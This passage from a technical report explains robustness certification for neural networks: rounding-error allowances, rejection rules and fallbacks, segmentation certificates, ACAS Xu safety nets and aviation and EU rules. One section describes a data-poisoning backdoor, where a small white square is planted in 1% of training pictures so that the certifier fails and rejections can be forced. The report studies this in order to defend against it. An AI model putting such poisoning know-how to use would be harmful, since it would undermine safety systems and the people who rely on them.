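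Exact fractions avoid rounding in the certifier but are slow. Tobler and colleagues needed 17 minutes to compute the Lipschitz bounds for their MNIST network and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, although each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify. Running the network in exact arithmetic would remove its rounding errors too, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this. They suggest training a different kind of network, with weights and activations restricted to coarse steps, so that rounding each result to the nearest step removes the error completely.

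Murray's method lets the network keep rounding and subtracts an allowance for it. Let $\hat m$ be the computed lead over a rival class, $L$ the Lipschitz constant of that lead, and $E_0$ and $E_\varepsilon$ the largest possible rounding errors in the lead at the input and anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The certificate requires

$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - E_0 - E_\varepsilon > 0$$

for every rival. The exact lead at the input is at least $\hat m - E_0$, it falls by at most $L\varepsilon$ on the way to any nearby input, and rounding there can take away another $E_\varepsilon$. In the opening example both errors can be as large as 1 and $\hat m$ is 1.5, so the method correctly refuses to certify. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

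The allowance lowers certified accuracy, though measuring the network's rounding errors with a 64-bit run recovers part of the loss:

| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding allowed for | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Certification takes 2 to 14 milliseconds per picture on a laptop for these networks. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the CIFAR-10 computation from 19 hours to under 20 seconds. The error bounds hold for any order of addition, which removes one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited, but they don't cover fused operations or specialised hardware. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem for deploying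 networks in low precision, the format in which Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt.

Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure for smoothing runs at essentially the same speed on images as the uncorrected one, and it produced very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested.

None of this arithmetic protects against programming mistakes like the one with tied scores. One answer is a proof-producing verifier, which outputs a proof that a small separate program can check. For branch and bound, the proof must cover every branch, so it grows with the search. Tobler and colleagues instead kept the certifier simple enough to verify directly in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. They estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it, and their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

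Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the machine-checked proofs of the newer method, and audited the definitions and main theorems by hand. This suggests that such proofs are becoming easier to produce. The proofs cover the mathematics but not the program that issues the certificates, which is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

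## Certificates in safety-critical systems

The word "certified" means something different in aviation than in machine learning. An aviation authority certifies a system by approving it for use after examining how the manufacturer designed and tested it. In machine learning, a certificate is a property that a program has proved, usually about a single input, so a network can have a certified accuracy of 60% without any authority having approved it.

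### Before deployment and during use

Researchers compute most certificates before deployment, on a test set. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls this offline certification. It produces a statistic, such as certified accuracy, which applies to new inputs only if they resemble the test inputs. Even then, a user can't tell from the statistic whether the next input has a certificate.

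In online certification, the system computes a radius for each input as it arrives. If the radius is large enough, the system uses the label. Otherwise it rejects the input and turns to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports how many unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures such a rule rejects with the Lipschitz network SortNet. Suppose a content moderation service receives 10,000 similar pictures a day, and its staff need 30 seconds to check each rejected one:

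| Smallest radius accepted | Unaltered pictures rejected | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 72 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 83 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the service checks 2,200 pictures by hand. If an attacker changed one of the other 7,800 by less than 0.1, the certificate guarantees that the original would have received the same label. A change of 0.1 is small, equivalent to about 25 grey levels in one colour channel of one pixel.

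### Certified detection on ordinary networks

The same paper derives a rejection rule by asking what a successful attack must look like. Suppose an attack moves a picture $x$ from class A to class B, giving the altered picture $\hat x$. Before the attack, A led B by at least the original margin $q(x)$. Afterwards, B leads A by at least the new margin $q(\hat x)$. The gap between the two scores has therefore changed by at least the sum of the margins, and the Lipschitz constant limits that change:

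$$q(x) + q(\hat x) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

So a small successful attack can't produce a picture with a large margin. The original margin is unknown but can't be negative, so rejecting every picture with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$ catches every successful attack of size up to $\varepsilon$.

Dividing that threshold by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ gives the radius rule, so both rules should reject the same pictures on the same network. Yet the paper reports that the margin rule rejects 10.5% of unaltered pictures at 0.1, compared with 22% for the radius rule. A different constant in one of the calculations could explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, planning with the higher rates is safer.

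Ordinary networks have no useful value of $L$, so the paper also proposes two detectors that estimate a local value. They attack the incoming picture themselves and measure how quickly the margin falls. These are the results, with ranges covering both detectors:

| Network and attack size | Successful attacks rejected | Unaltered pictures rejected | Attacks rejected with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
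| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 100% | 30% | 75–76% |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 100% | 93–94% | 79–83% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 0.1 | 99.5–99.7% | 9% | 20–64% |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet, 0.1 | 97–100% | 3–4% | 35–63% |

The detectors work on existing networks without retraining, and their rejection rates on ImageNet are low enough to be practical. But the figures in the last column can only be computed on a test set. A rejection counts as proved if the local estimate is at least as large as a value that depends on both the attacked picture and the original. In use, the original isn't available, so nobody can tell which rejections are proved. The detectors also never prove that an accepted picture is safe. In attacks designed to evade them, up to 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet pictures got past one detector and up to 0.9% got past the other.

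### An attacker can force rejections

Rejecting uncertain inputs protects the system from acting on a wrong label, but it lets an attacker overload the fallback. In the moderation example, someone who uploads 5,000 pictures close to the decision boundary every day adds 42 hours of work a day.

Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect with two formulas. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that the system rejects. If the fallback is a less accurate program, the average quality of the answers is

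$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

If the fallback is slower or more expensive, the average cost is

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

For example, suppose the network is right on 95% of the inputs it accepts and the fallback is right on 70% of the rest. At a rejection rate of 22%, the system is right 89.5% of the time. If an attacker raises the rejection rate to 90%, the system's accuracy falls to 72.5%.

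The attack plants a backdoor during training by adding pictures with a small white square in one corner and random labels. The network can't learn a stable answer for pictures with the square, so its margins on them are small and the certifier fails. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to lower the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points.

Offline certification doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the test pictures lack the square. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, the share of ordinary test digits with a certificate for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel fell only slightly, from 92.1% to 91.5%, but for digits with the square it fell from 92.3% to 15.7%. In a car, the square could be a sticker on a road sign that makes the system hand control to the driver. Existing backdoor defences had little or no effect.

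In the networks trained for certification at a size of 0.05, 93.6% of the digits with the square still had a certificate. Accuracy on such digits averaged only 8.8% across the five sizes tested, so most of those certificates must have been for wrong labels. Online certification would have accepted them, which is worse than rejecting the digits.

### Time limits favour one-pass methods

The certified detection paper gives "tens of milliseconds" as the time available for perception in a self-driving car, but its detectors take 0.19 to 0.77 seconds per ImageNet image on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. Randomized smoothing needs hundreds to thousands of network runs, and Brau and colleagues consider even the faster, incomplete verifiers too slow for real-time systems. A Lipschitz network gets its radius from the same run that produces the label.

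The difference is larger for tasks with more outputs. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "pedestrian". Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built Lipschitz networks for this task. Each pixel has its own certified radius, computed from its margin, but an attacker has to share one budget among all the pixels. The Lipschitz constant limits how far all the scores together can move, so an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change the labels of a set of pixels only if

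$$\sum_i r_i^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2$$

where $r_i$ is the radius of pixel $i$. To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares until the budget runs out. Suppose five pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2, and the attack has size 0.1. Four of the radii are below 0.1, but the first three squares add up to 0.0086 and the fourth would bring the total to 0.015, above the limit of 0.01. The attack can therefore change at most three labels.

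These are the shares of pixels in street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that each method certified as correctly labelled:

| Method | L2 size | Certified pixels | Network runs | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.1 | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.1 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

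Smoothing certifies more pixels, especially at the larger size, but it takes a minute per image, which is too slow for a car. The smoothing results also come from only 100 images. The Lipschitz method can still certify at run time, without the true labels, how many pixels would keep their current label.

Massena and colleagues also trained a network to find polyps in pictures from inside the bowel. For attacks with an L2 norm of up to 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network misses at most 61% of polyp pixels on average, including those it misses without an attack. Computing the certificate takes about 0.05 seconds, which is fast enough to use during an examination, but a guarantee this weak would be of little help to a doctor.

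### The threshold needs a physical reason

A certified L2 radius of 0.1 is tiny for a large picture. Spread evenly over the three million colour values of a street scene, it allows a change of 0.014 grey levels per value. An error of one grey level in every value has an L2 size of about 7, or 70 times the radius. Ordinary camera noise would rarely change a picture in the worst direction, so the network may still work well, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

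The certified detection paper advises choosing the largest radius at which the rejection rate on unaltered pictures is still acceptable. This choice depends on how many rejections the operator can tolerate and has no connection to what an attacker can do. The paper also lists stickers on traffic signs among the threats that an L2 limit covers. But the largest L2 size it tested on ImageNet was 1, far below the 60 needed to turn a small black patch white.

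A better argument starts from the equipment's error limits. If a manufacturer can show that a sensor's error never exceeds a certain amount per value, the system needs a certificate that covers every combination of errors up to that amount. This is easiest when the inputs are physical measurements. If an aircraft's equipment measures the distance to another aircraft to within 100 feet and its bearing to within 2 degrees, an engineer can use a verifier to check exactly that range of inputs. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign, because sensor specifications don't limit such changes.

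### Aircraft collision avoidance

Formal guarantees have worked best for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that has few inputs and written requirements. Its horizontal logic takes seven numbers that describe an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

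The designers used an optimization method to compute the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction, while current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

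In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of early versions of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They proved, for example, that one network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Because this property specifies the correct advice, the proof shows that the network is right throughout a region of inputs, whereas a certified radius shows only that a prediction is stable.

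Ten properties don't cover every situation, but the table does. A safety net, in this field, is a small extra table that stores the correct advisory wherever the network might be wrong. As Christensen and colleagues describe the original design, it works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes. With the speeds and the time to closest approach held fixed, 304,000 three-dimensional boxes were enough.
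2. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give there agrees with the original table.
3. If the verifier can't confirm this, the table's entry for that box goes into the safety net.
4. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

The network agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the safety net needed 162 kilobytes, compared with 122 megabytes for the network. The safety net is also an unusually good fallback because it gives the correct advisory immediately and an attacker can't make it less effective by triggering it repeatedly.

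Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They checked every point of a fine grid, and their networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. The combined system was smaller than the table by a factor of almost a thousand for the horizontal version and more than ten for the vertical one. However, their guarantee of "100% correct" outputs holds only at the grid points, while the boxes of the original design also cover everything in between. The guarantee applies to an aircraft between grid points only if the system first moves its measurements to a grid point.

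### Why camera perception is harder

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) attributes the limited use of robustness proofs to network size, and describes exact verification as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. The winner of the 2026 verification contest resolved every question about VGG-16, a far larger network, although some of the questions allowed changes to only one pixel.

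The lack of a written requirement is a more basic obstacle. An engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few inequalities, but nobody can write down which combinations of 150,528 colour values show a pedestrian. Researchers instead take a labelled picture and require the network to give the same label to every picture close to it. That requirement covers a small ball around each test picture and leaves out almost all the pictures a camera will take. Researchers also cannot divide the whole input space into boxes, as they did for ACAS Xu, because there are too many inputs.

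Camera systems can still meet some aviation requirements in other ways. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted machine learning, including a runway sign classifier, into conventional aviation development processes. That work reached at most level C, the middle of five criticality levels. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above level C.

### What official texts require

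The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, deals most directly with proofs. It describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An engineer could use it to plan and document the computation of certified radii, but it does not set a minimum radius that a network must reach.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Two of its objectives concern changes to the input:

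- **Stability (LM-12).** The applicant should verify that the trained model copes with expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across all the conditions it is meant to operate in.
- **Robustness (LM-13).** The applicant should test the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs unlike the training data, and on adversarial cases.

EASA calls formal methods "promising" for the robustness objective but notes that they seem limited to "local evaluations", which fairly describes a certified radius. Neither objective requires a certified radius or lists a confidence score as evidence. Elsewhere in the guidance, EASA expects that formal methods or similar techniques will be needed to check that a model keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the aircraft's hardware. This check addresses the risk that the network in use differs from the verified one.

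By 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had tried formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They found the methods useful for assessing stability and robustness, but concluded that the tools need to scale better.

EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's summary of the evidence it expects includes robustness testing within the declared operating conditions. In 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of its guidance for comment. The draft extends the guidance to systems that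 may operate with no person present.

The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, AS6983, for developing machine learning systems. Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in August 2026. They cite a study that set out how the evidence for an ACAS Xu safety net would meet the standard's objectives. The study's central argument was that the ACAS Xu lookup table is the specification, so exact agreement with the table verifies every requirement.

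Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must state the accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For aircraft, the requirements take effect through EASA's rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

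Article 15 doesn't mention certified radii or softmax confidence, and it gives no numerical threshold for "appropriate". A manufacturer could include certified accuracy in its evidence of robustness and justify the chosen radius. A high confidence score would be much weaker evidence, since adversarial examples can also receive high scores. The article also allows backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, which would cover a system that rejects inputs with small certified radii, provided the fallback can handle the volume of rejected inputs.
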